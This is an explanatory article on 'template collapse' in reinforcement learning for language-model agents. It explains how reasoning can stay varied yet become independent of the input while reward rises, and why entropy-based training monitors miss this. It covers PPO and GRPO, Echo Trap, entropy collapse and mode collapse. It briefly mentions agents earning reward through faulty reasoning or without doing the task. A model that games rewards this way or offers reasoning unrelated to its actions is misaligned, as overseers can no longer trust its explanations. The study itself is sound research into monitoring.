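# Template collapse: rising reward and generic reasoning in reinforcement learning for language-model agents

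## How language-model agents are trained and monitored

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment, such as a puzzle or a shopping website, over one or more turns. It usually writes out its reasoning before each action. Developers often train these agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, the environment scores the attempts, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

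An agent's score may not show how it reasoned. Suppose an agent must push a box onto a target in a small grid. One agent writes that the box is two squares left of the target, so it must walk to the box's left side and push right twice. Another writes for every grid that it will approach the box and then push it to the target. On some grids the second agent's moves still work, and the environment rewards them because only the moves count toward the score.

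*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an attempt at a box-pushing puzzle in which the model succeeded despite faulty reasoning. The player stood directly below the box, with a wall on either side. The model wrote that it had reached the target on the right and would "push the target", then issued the moves right, right, up. The first two moves ran into the wall, and the third happened to push the box into the target's row. Two turns later the box was on the target and the model received its reward. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same group, introduced the term template collapse for a more general failure, in which a model's reasoning still varies across attempts at the same input but no longer depends on the input.

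### One training iteration

The main runs in *RAGEN-2* train Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with about three billion parameters, for up to 400 iterations. Each iteration starts from 8 prompts, each of which gives a starting situation and instructions, such as a particular grid and the rules of the puzzle. The current model attempts each prompt 16 times, for a total of 128 attempts, or rollouts. The 16 rollouts from one prompt usually differ because the model samples its words at random.

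At each turn of a rollout, the model's input, X, consists of the instructions, all observations so far, and the model's own earlier reasoning and actions. The model writes a reasoning trace, Z, and then an action. The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation and a reward. On the grid puzzles, a rollout lasts at most five turns of two actions each, and its score is the sum of its rewards. Output that lacks the required markers around the reasoning or the answer incurs a 0.1 penalty. Apart from that format check, the reasoning is not scored.

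Once the 128 rollouts are complete, the training software converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than a baseline for its prompt, and uses the advantages to adjust the model's parameters. Each gradient step uses 32 rollouts, so one iteration takes four steps and a full run of 400 iterations takes 1,600. Because the updated model produces the next 128 rollouts, a behavior strengthened in one iteration will appear more often in the next iteration's training data.

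### The policy gradient and the advantage

The policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters so that good rollouts become more probable and bad ones less so. For a prompt x with G rollouts, Wang and colleagues write the part of the update that comes from the reward as

$$g_{\text{task}}(x)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid x),\qquad A_i=R_i-\bar R(x).$$

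θ stands for the parameters, π for the policy, τᵢ for the i-th rollout, Rᵢ for its score and R̄(x) for the average score of all rollouts from that prompt. The gradient of the log-probability points toward parameters that make rollout i more likely. The advantage Aᵢ scales the step in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this product of advantage and log-probability gradient among the most common estimators in the field.

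If four rollouts from one grid score 1, 1, 0 and 0, subtracting their average of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The update then makes the first two rollouts more likely relative to the last two. If all four had scored 1, or all four 0, every advantage would be zero and the reward would contribute nothing to the update.

The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model wrote, including those in its reasoning. In the formula above, the same advantage multiplies every term in that sum, so a muddled explanation before a lucky move receives the same reinforcement as the move.

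### PPO and GRPO

The two dominant algorithms in this literature, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Both limit the size of a single update by clipping the ratio between a choice's new and old probability, which takes away the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO with this clipping, and GRPO kept it.

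PPO, as trainers usually run it, relies on a critic, a second learned model that predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point. The standard recipe, Generalized Advantage Estimation, compares the prediction before and after each step:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where r is the reward, V the critic's prediction, s the situation at that step, and γ and λ two settings between 0 and 1. *RAGEN-2* sets both to 1. The intermediate predictions then cancel in pairs, and what remains is the reward actually collected from step t onward, minus V at step t. The advantage is the outcome less the critic's forecast.

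GRPO does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to save computation, and the saving is large because the critic is typically as big as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In place of a forecast, GRPO uses the group of rollouts from the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

In the example with scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that trainers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because a completion's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others for the same prompt.

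When every rollout for a prompt gets the same score, GRPO and PPO can assign different advantages because they use different baselines. If four rollouts all score 1, the numerator under GRPO is zero for each of them. Under PPO it is zero only if the critic predicted 1. If the critic predicted 0.8 at the start, every rollout would begin with an advantage of +0.2. The formula with the prompt average describes GRPO more closely than PPO, although Wang and colleagues use PPO for their main runs. They also test GRPO and two later algorithms, DAPO and Dr. GRPO.

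Neither PPO nor GRPO is better on every task. In *RAGEN*'s experiments, mostly on a model with half a billion parameters, PPO trained for longer than GRPO before breaking down on two of the tasks, but GRPO was more stable on FrozenLake, a navigation game with random slips. *RAGEN* suggests that the slips may make future reward hard for PPO's critic to predict.

### The KL penalty and the entropy bonus

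Trainers commonly add two terms to the objective that do not use the reward. Such terms are called regularizers. The full objective in *RAGEN-2*, which training tries to maximize, amounts to

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[A]-\alpha\cdot\text{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\cdot\text{Entropy}(\pi_\theta).$$

The first term is shorthand for the reward-driven part above. The second, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The third, the entropy bonus, rewards varied outputs. The coefficients α and β set the weights of the penalty and the bonus.

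Suppose the reference model gives each of two words a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is the average, under the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probability: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Entropy, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability, has fallen from 0.69 to 0.33. Both terms push the policy back toward an even split. The push is weak because *RAGEN* used a coefficient of 0.001 for each term in its plain version, and *RAGEN-2* keeps that value for the entropy bonus. But it applies to every rollout regardless of score, so it continues even when equal scores reduce the first term to zero.

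Training recipes use different regularizers. The GRPO objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* includes a KL penalty, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning with tools, omits it. Wang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty in StarPO-S, the stabilized version of their training method, but kept the entropy bonus. Researchers who attribute template collapse to "regularization" therefore need to specify which of the two terms was active.

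### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from small, artificial tasks that researchers can control. Some tasks give dense rewards, which come in graded amounts or at intermediate steps, and others reward only success.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent must push boxes onto targets. It cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The reward is dense: +1 for each box moved onto a target, −1 for each box moved off one, +10 for finishing and −0.1 for every action. An agent that solves a one-box puzzle in six actions earns 10.4, while one that takes ten actions without moving a box onto a target earns −1.

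In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An action goes as intended a third of the time in *RAGEN* and 98% of the time in *RAGEN-2*, so FrozenLake results from the first paper are weak evidence about the second.

Bandit, which only the earlier study uses, is a single choice between two options with suggestive names such as Dragon and Phoenix. One option always gives a reward of 0.15. The other gives a reward of 1 with a probability of one in four and otherwise nothing. The option that is better on average therefore goes unrewarded three times out of four, so the reward is neither dense nor a reliable sign of success.

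MetaMathQA consists of math problems with a single correct answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 on the first attempt, and the reward halves with each retry, so *RAGEN-2* classes it as dense. However, the paper's training settings allow only one turn with one action, so there are no retries and the reward is either 1 or 0. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number from a given set of numbers. The paper's overview calls Countdown's reward binary, but the detailed description includes a reward of 0.1 for an expression that uses the right numbers but misses the target.

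WebShop is a simulated online store in which the agent searches, clicks and buys to meet a request, such as one for a red shirt under $30. Its reward is dense, meaning it depends on how well the purchase matches the request. *RAGEN-2* adds two tasks with dense rewards: SearchQA, where the agent answers questions by repeated web searches, and DeepCoder, where it writes Python programs and gets more reward for each test they pass.

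### What trainers watch

A run can last hundreds of iterations and produce tens of thousands of rollouts, too many to read, so trainers follow a few summary metrics. The table lists the metrics Wang and colleagues tracked in the earlier study and how they interpreted each one.

| Signal | What it measures | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or success rate | Average score, or the share of a fixed set of test prompts that the agent solves | A rise means learning; a plateau or drop means trouble |
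| Entropy | How unpredictable the sampled text is, token by token | A steady decline accompanies learning; a sharp drop suggests premature narrowing, and erratic jumps suggest breakdown |
| Reward spread | Standard deviation of reward across rollouts from the same prompt | A wide spread means varied behavior and room to learn; a sudden collapse means the rollouts have become alike |
| Gradient norm | The size of the update vector | Spikes mean unstable training |
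| Response length | Tokens per rollout | Verbosity and depth of reasoning; swings suggest a change in planning style or confidence |

*RAGEN-2* also uses some of these numbers to decide when to stop training. It ends a run when reward variance stays below a tenth of its early level for five iterations in a row, or when the success rate on the test prompts stays under 1% for five evaluations.

Researchers monitor training mainly through reward and entropy. According to Wang and colleagues, they treat reward as a sign of stable outcomes and entropy as a sign of stable reasoning. *RAGEN-2* calls entropy "the standard reasoning-stability monitor" in its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. But falling entropy is ambiguous, because it can mean either that the model has learned the task and become confident or that it has settled on one phrase.

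All five signals either average over rollouts or compare rollouts from the same prompt, so none of them compares the reasoning for one grid with the reasoning for another. An agent that words one generic plan in sixteen different ways will show high entropy on every grid, and if its moves succeed often enough, its reward will look good too.

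## What template collapse is

In template collapse, an agent's reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the input. The variation hides the failure, because if the agent wrote the same sentence every time, its entropy would drop to almost zero and a trainer would probably notice.

The definition covers only the reasoning trace Z, which ends where the action begins. An agent's reasoning can therefore collapse even if its behavior does not. For example, it might write the same generic plan for two grids, then push left in one and right in the other.

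### Where the term comes from

The term comes from one research group, which has used it in three versions of the same work. The earliest, *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Wang, Gui and colleagues, is on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It defines template collapse as conditional entropy staying high while mutual information drops. Conditional entropy, H(Z|X), measures how much the reasoning varies across repeated attempts at the same input. Mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much can be inferred from the reasoning about which input produced it. In April 2026, *RAGEN-2* kept the term and worked out the theory at length. The abstract for ICML 2026 describes template collapse more briefly as "stable entropy alongside input-agnostic boilerplate".

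These wordings differ slightly, because a drop is a change during training and boilerplate is a state. A model's mutual information can drop by half while its reasoning still depends on the input. Entropy can also be stable at a low level, which the ICLR wording rules out. The term is clearest when it refers to the end state, in which the wording varies but depends little or not at all on the input. A partial fall in mutual information then counts as movement toward that state.

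"Reasoning collapse", the phrase in both titles, is broader than template collapse. In their survey of earlier work, Wang and colleagues use it for explanations that become more templated, less diverse and less connected to the input. The term "template collapse" separates these changes, because explanations can become less connected to the input without becoming less diverse.

The paper's opening illustration contrasts input-driven reasoning, which adapts to the current state, with templated reasoning, which is nearly identical from one input to the next. For general readers, Wang and colleagues compare templated reasoning to a student who memorizes a fill-in-the-blank essay and uses it for every question. The comparison is loose, because a reader could use the filled-in blanks to match each essay to its question but could not match a fully collapsed model's reasoning to its input.

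### Entropy within and across inputs

The definition rests on a standard identity from information theory:

$$H(Z)=H(Z\mid X)+I(X;Z).$$

H(Z), the marginal entropy, measures how unpredictable a trace is to someone who draws it from the whole pool without knowing its input. H(Z|X) measures how unpredictable it remains once that person knows the input. Mutual information is H(Z) minus H(Z|X). It is symmetric, so it also measures how much a trace reduces uncertainty about the input.

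Mutual information is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about the input, so it is at most 2 bits for four equally likely inputs and at most 3 bits for the eight prompts in one *RAGEN-2* iteration. A value in bits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of inputs.

Wang and colleagues also write mutual information as an average over inputs and traces:

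$$I(X;Z)=\sum_{x,z}P(x)\,\pi(z\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(z\mid x)}{\bar\pi(z)},\qquad \bar\pi(z)=\sum_{x}P(x)\,\pi(z\mid x).$$

P(x) is the probability that input x comes up. The fraction's numerator is the probability of the trace under its own input, and the denominator is the trace's average probability across all inputs. If each trace has the same probability under every input, the ratio is always 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both zero. Mutual information also equals the average KL divergence between each input's distribution of traces and the pooled distribution.

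The identity holds for any two random variables with finite entropies, so it is not evidence about language models. It shows that two quantities can move independently and that an entropy monitor tracks only one of them. Researchers cannot compute the exact values for long texts, so Wang and colleagues treat the identity as conceptual and use estimates in practice.

### The four regimes in a small example

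Suppose an agent meets four equally likely grids, and its reasoning is always one of a few fixed phrasings. In the healthy case, each grid has two phrasings of its own, and the agent picks either with equal probability. If the grid is known, two phrasings are equally likely, so H(Z|X) is 1 bit. If it is not known, all eight are equally likely, so H(Z) is 3 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 2 bits. Every phrasing identifies its grid, so this is the most that four grids allow.

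Now suppose the agent uses the same two phrasings for all four grids. Someone who knows the grid still has to guess between two equally likely phrasings, so H(Z|X) is still 1 bit. But H(Z) is now also 1 bit, so knowing the grid no longer helps predict the phrasing. Mutual information has fallen from 2 bits to 0 with no change in conditional entropy.

Removing the coin flip from each case gives two more. Wang and colleagues name all four combinations:

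| Regime | Phrasings in the example | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Two for each grid, eight in all | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Template collapse | The same two for every grid | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Compressed reasoning | One for each grid, four in all | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Low-entropy collapse | The same one for every grid | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An entropy monitor measures only the third column, so it cannot distinguish diverse reasoning from template collapse, or compressed reasoning from low-entropy collapse. Wang and colleagues single out template collapse because it is a bad state with a reassuring entropy reading. Low-entropy collapse gives a low reading, which may prompt someone to read the traces.

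The paper calls diverse reasoning the desired regime and describes compressed reasoning as faithful to the input but "overly deterministic". Whether that determinism is a fault depends on the task. If a grid has one short solution, an agent that explains it the same way each time may have learned that solution. The paper also sets no numerical boundary between high and low on either axis, so the regimes are more useful for describing which way reasoning is shifting than for classifying individual runs.

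### Mixing in a shared template

A model can also drift toward a template gradually. Suppose the agent from the healthy case begins, half the time, to use one of two new phrasings that are the same for all four grids. Each grid now has four equally likely phrasings, two specific and two shared. H(Z|X) rises from 1 bit to 2, while mutual information falls from 2 bits to 1. A trainer who takes high entropy as a sign of healthy reasoning would think the model had improved.

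The next table extends the example to other mixing weights, where the weight a is the share of attempts that use a shared phrasing.

| Weight a | Marginal entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 bits | 1.00 bit | 2.0 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.27 bits | 1.47 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 0.5 | 3.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 1.0 bit |
| 0.9 | 1.67 bits | 1.47 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 1 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0.0 bits |

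Conditional entropy rises and then returns to its starting value, so it is the same in the first and last rows. It is also the same in the rows for 0.1 and 0.9, although one model has kept nine-tenths of its input dependence and the other only one-tenth. Monitoring marginal entropy instead doesn't work either, because it is 3 bits both at the start and at the halfway point.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a model replaces a share a of its reasoning with text from a distribution that ignores the input, at most (1 − a) of the original mutual information remains:

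$$p_a(z\mid x)=(1-a)\,p(z\mid x)+a\,q(z)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad I_a(X;Z)\le(1-a)\,I(X;Z).$$

Here q is the shared template distribution. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between each input's distribution and the pool, and mixing adds q with the same weight, a, to both. KL divergence is jointly convex, so the divergence between two mixtures is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts. The template parts are both q and have zero divergence, so each input's new divergence is at most (1 − a) times its old one. Averaging over inputs gives the bound.

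In the table, the model keeps exactly (1 − a) of the mutual information because the shared phrasings are new, so a reader can tell that they are generic. The loss is larger when the shared text overlaps with the specific text. Suppose the agent picks at random from all eight original phrasings half the time, whatever the grid. A phrasing specific to one grid may then appear on another, and mutual information falls to about 0.45 bits, well under the bound of 1 bit.

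The lemma compares a policy with a diluted copy of itself. It does not show that reinforcement learning dilutes policies this way, and in real training the undiluted part also changes and could become more specific. Wang and colleagues give a second relation that holds for any change in the policy. The change in mutual information equals the change in marginal entropy minus the change in conditional entropy. At the halfway point, conditional entropy has risen by 1 bit and marginal entropy has not changed, so mutual information has fallen by 1 bit. They argue, without deriving it, that an entropy bonus could plausibly have this effect because it rewards variety for each input but not differences between inputs.

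### When one procedure fits every input

Some tasks have a single correct method. An agent that sorts lists of numbers could write, in various wordings, that it will compare neighbors, swap any pair that is out of order, and repeat until nothing changes. This plan is correct for every list, but it still meets the definition of template collapse because the wording varies and does not depend on the list.

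If the agent instead writes out each step, such as noting that 7 is larger than 3 and swapping them, its trace contains numbers from the list. The trace then has high mutual information with the input, even though the method is the same for every list. Mutual information therefore depends on how much of the input-specific work the agent writes down. An agent that writes only the general plan may still do that work inside the network as it produces its action, so low mutual information alone does not show that the agent ignored its input.

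A partial fall in mutual information, like a fall in entropy, can reflect healthy specialization. Suppose two of the four grids require a push to the left and the other two a push to the right. An untrained agent describes each grid in full, so its traces carry 2 bits of information about the grid. After training, it writes only the direction, which carries 1 bit. The mutual information has halved, but the traces still contain everything the agent needs to choose the correct push.

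### When the reasoning copies the input

High mutual information can be just as misleading. An agent could begin each trace by copying out the grid and then add one of several generic plans. Every trace would identify its grid, so mutual information would be at its maximum. The plans would vary between attempts, so the agent would be classified in the diverse regime without reasoning about the puzzle. The student's essay also passes because the words in the blanks identify the question.

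Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct. Suppose the healthy agent used the next grid's phrasings for each grid, describing B when it saw A, C when it saw B, and so on. Every trace would be wrong, but each would still identify exactly which grid produced it, so mutual information would stay at 2 bits. Wang and colleagues criticize standard monitors for measuring variety instead of relevance. Their measure detects whether reasoning changes when the input changes, which is necessary for relevance but does not guarantee it.

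Researchers who study the faithfulness of reasoning ask whether a stated explanation reflects the real basis of a decision. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from template collapse, noting that an explanation can remain self-consistent while becoming less sensitive to its input. Conversely, an agent's reasoning can reflect its input without guiding its action, as when the agent copies out the grid and then acts on something else.

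### Later turns

From the second turn on, the input includes the model's own earlier reasoning, which makes input dependence harder to interpret.

Suppose a collapsed agent picks one of two generic phrasings at random on its first turn and repeats it on its second. The second turn's input fully determines the second trace, because that input contains the first phrasing. The second trace therefore has 1 bit of mutual information with its input and a conditional entropy of 0, so it counts as compressed reasoning even though neither trace contains anything about the grid.

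Wang and colleagues define X and Z in two ways. In the main text, X is the full context at one turn and Z is the reasoning at that turn, and this definition gives the misleading result. In the formal appendix, X is the starting prompt and Z is the whole reasoning trajectory. Under the appendix's definition, the repeated phrase adds no mutual information, because the choice of phrase never depended on the prompt.

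The paper offers measurements for the first turn alone and for turns sampled from the whole rollout. Repetition of earlier reasoning can't affect the first-turn measurements, because there is none to repeat. But they would miss a model whose reasoning starts well and becomes generic later, a pattern mentioned in the paper's survey of related work. Measurements across all turns could catch that change, but they could also count a model's repetition of its own earlier words as a response to the environment.

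### Templates supplied on purpose

Some training methods deliberately give the model reasoning templates. In *TemplateRL*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2025) built a library of templates for mathematical problems. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branching solution paths, to find good solutions to 500 problems. From each solution they kept only the sequence of abstract steps, such as posing the next sub-question. Each template also has a complexity score, which is the average number of given conditions in the problems it came from.

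For each new training problem, the software retrieves the templates with the closest complexity scores, and the model fills in the steps one at a time. With two templates per problem, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 55.8% on five benchmarks, while the same model trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 43.8%.

These templates are not template collapse. Two unrelated problems with the same number of conditions may receive the same sequence of steps, but the model still has to fill in each step with the quantities and relations of the specific problem. Repeated structure lowers mutual information only when it replaces text that would have differed between inputs. The benchmark scores do not measure how much the completed steps depended on the problem, so they are not enough to determine which of the four regimes the method belongs to.

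*TemplateRL* also shows how much the result depends on what counts as input. Suppose each problem comes with two equally likely templates, and every trace reveals which one the model followed. If the input X is the problem alone, the choice of template adds 1 bit to conditional entropy. If X is everything the model sees, including the template, the same traces add that bit to mutual information instead.

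### Input dependence and the quality of reasoning

The definition of template collapse does not involve reward or correctness. A model can collapse while its reward rises, holds steady or falls, and its generic plan may be right or wrong. A drop in input dependence is a change in the distribution of the model's texts, and it does not by itself show that the reasoning got worse. Judging that requires a standard for good reasoning, which the definition does not provide.

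In some of Wang and colleagues' runs, success rose while estimated mutual information fell. All of these runs trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, and the paper gives one figure per setting. In one comparison, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring rollouts for each prompt, while the estimate of mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

A separate set of runs used retrieval accuracy, which is how often a trace is more probable under its own input than under any other input in the batch. Selecting training data by response length raised retrieval accuracy from 0.54 to 0.91, but the best success rate was 16%, almost the same as the 17% without selection. The highest success rate in that set, 45%, came from a run with a retrieval accuracy of only 0.36. These estimates come from too few runs to establish how closely input dependence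 tracks performance in general, but they show that a trainer cannot infer one from the other in a particular run.

The same table reports whether each run collapsed, but there "collapsed" means that the success rate fell below 1% at some point in training. The length-selected run collapsed in that sense, though its reasoning remained easy to match to its inputs. To show that a fall in mutual information harmed a model's reasoning, researchers would need evidence that the task required the missing information and that the model could not use that information without writing it down.

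## Failures that look similar

Template collapse is one of several possible explanations when a trained agent's reasoning reads like boilerplate. The agent may have settled on a single sentence, come to find only the most common solutions, or learned to earn reward without doing the task. Its reasoning may also fit each input but misdescribe how it chose its action. Several of these failures can occur in the same run, so finding one does not rule out the others.

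### The Echo Trap

In an Echo Trap, an agent improves early in training and then keeps repeating phrasing that earned reward. Eventually its rollouts all earn nearly the same reward and training breaks down. Wang and colleagues introduced the term in *RAGEN* in April 2025, a year before *RAGEN-2*. They liken the trap to an earlier finding that models degrade when they train on model-generated text.

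Their main example comes from Bandit, where the prompt asks the model to judge from the names of two options which one has the higher average reward. Before training, one response linked Dragon with patience, strength and reliability, and Phoenix with speed, agility and creativity. Another reasoned that the names suggested different reward distributions and favored Phoenix. By step 150, the responses were near-copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no reason for the choice. The average length of the reasoning also fell from 66.0 tokens at the start to 25.6 at step 100 and 17.6 at step 200.

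Dragon has the higher average reward, so the late responses give the right choice but no longer explain it.

The example is weak evidence about whether responses depend on the input, because all the published responses are about the same two options. If every training prompt names the same pair, mutual information is close to zero both before and after training. A test for template collapse needs a task with many different inputs, such as Sokoban.

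A researcher can distinguish an Echo Trap from template collapse by running the model many times on one input. The agent writes nearly the same text each time in an Echo Trap but varies its wording in template collapse. If the repeated phrase is also the same for every input, the Echo Trap is a case of low-entropy collapse. An Echo Trap by definition also includes failed training, whereas an agent with template collapse can keep earning reward.

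Entropy alone is a less reliable guide. Wang and colleagues list falling entropy as one sign of the Echo Trap, but they also report that rapid rises and erratic swings in entropy often accompanied collapsed reasoning, as in their GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban. The section on warning signs covers these signals.

### Entropy collapse

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines entropy collapse as a large drop in a model's entropy during training, to a very low level. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on single-turn reasoning tasks, where the model answers a math problem once and a program checks the answer.

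Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families. They used three algorithms, including GRPO, and no KL penalty. Entropy fell almost immediately and kept sliding toward zero, while performance on validation problems rose. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had dropped by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The relationship fits a simple curve:

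$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

R is validation performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. As H falls to zero, R rises to its maximum of b − a. The reported percentages are consistent with this shape. For a hypothetical model that starts with an entropy of 0.3, the curve predicts 76% of the possible gain by the time entropy has fallen by 73%.

A fitted curve shows that two quantities move together, but not that lost entropy causes the gain or that the ceiling is unavoidable. Interventions are better evidence. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, two entropy-control methods from Cui and colleagues beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's improvements were 15.0% on AIME24 and 14.6% on AIME25, which are sets of competition problems. These results suggest that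 an early loss of entropy had been limiting the models' performance, although the methods also change the updates.

Other work suggests that entropy can be too high. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses low entropy as the reward itself, without using correct answers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares two versions of the KL penalty on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the trained policy's outputs and discourages text that the reference model would rarely write. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs and discourages the policy from dropping anything the reference model would write. Reverse KL worked better, which the paper tentatively attributes to forward KL keeping entropy higher than is useful for math. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* finds that models with more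 severe entropy collapse have less accurate confidence.

Entropy collapse lowers conditional entropy, which stays high in template collapse. It doesn't necessarily lower mutual information, because a model can still write a different fixed solution for each problem. A researcher who sees low entropy can therefore compare traces from different problems. The model has compressed its reasoning if the traces differ in ways that match the problems, and has reached low-entropy collapse if they are all the same.

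Training software usually reports entropy per token, while H(Z|X) covers the whole trace, so a per-token reading near zero does not prove that a model always writes the same trace for a given input. A trace of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of only 0.01 per token has a total entropy of 10 (using natural logarithms), which is as much uncertainty as a choice among about 22,000 equally likely traces.

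### Loss of coverage over many attempts

A model can become more reliable on a single attempt while solving fewer problems over many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each problem in a set with probability 0.2. After training, it solves half of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 20% to 45%. But with 16 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 97% of the set and the trained model only 50%.

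In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) concluded that current RLVR methods do not produce fundamentally new reasoning patterns and that trained models stay within the limits of their base models. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) summarize the underlying result in *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, writing that RLVR raises pass@1 but base models reach a higher pass@k when k is large. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also describe how pass@k often drops while pass@1 improves.

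A model can reach a high pass@k without reasoning well. If it guesses a problem's answer correctly 1% of the time, it has about a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Part of a base model's advantage at large k could therefore come from luck, and researchers would need to read its correct solutions to find out how much. Yue and colleagues also leave open the possibility that agents behave differently. They suggest that the limit may come from weak exploration or a lack of multi-turn interaction, which could give a model new experience.

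GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the narrowing to the training objective. They ask what policy would maximize the reward minus a KL penalty if training worked perfectly. With α as the weight of the penalty, the answer for the usual reverse KL is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\alpha}.$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each output y and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For any two outputs, this gives

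$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\alpha}.$$

If the reference model assigns two outputs equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times more likely. *RAGEN* used the same weight in its plain version. GX-Chen and colleagues note that an entropy bonus has the same problem. If both outputs earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, so a rare correct solution remains less likely than a common one, whatever the penalty weight.

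GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a task with two correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, the model used in *RAGEN-2*'s main runs, to output either 1 or 2 at random, and gave both answers a reward of 1. Across a range of penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs eventually produced only one answer. In most of them, that answer was 1, which the base model already favored.

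The formula does not fully explain this result. Both answers earn the same reward, so the ideal policy would keep both, in the base model's ratio. Another plausible cause is that later updates reinforced chance differences among early samples.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a small bonus to correct outputs that the reference model finds less likely. If one correct answer is four times as likely as another under the reference model, and the penalty weight is 0.001, a bonus of about 0.0014 for the less likely answer makes the two equally likely under the ideal policy. With MARA, many runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often.

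The evidence from a more natural task is mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer open-ended chat questions. After ordinary GRPO, the model scored lower than the base model on a measure of semantic diversity (0.193 versus 0.220) but higher on a measure of varied word sequences (0.497 versus 0.413). The average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

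Researchers disagree about the cause of the narrowing. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to reverse KL, which concentrates on one kind of solution, and instead approximates forward KL within each group of rollouts. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that the direction of the KL matters less than the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards. They say that the familiar contrast between the two directions applies to models too rigid to match their target distribution, and that a language model is flexible enough to match it.

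*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting that effect. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability. If two outcomes both earn 1 but occur 90% and 10% of the time, their adjusted rewards are about 1.1 and 10, so the rare outcome receives more reinforcement each time it occurs.

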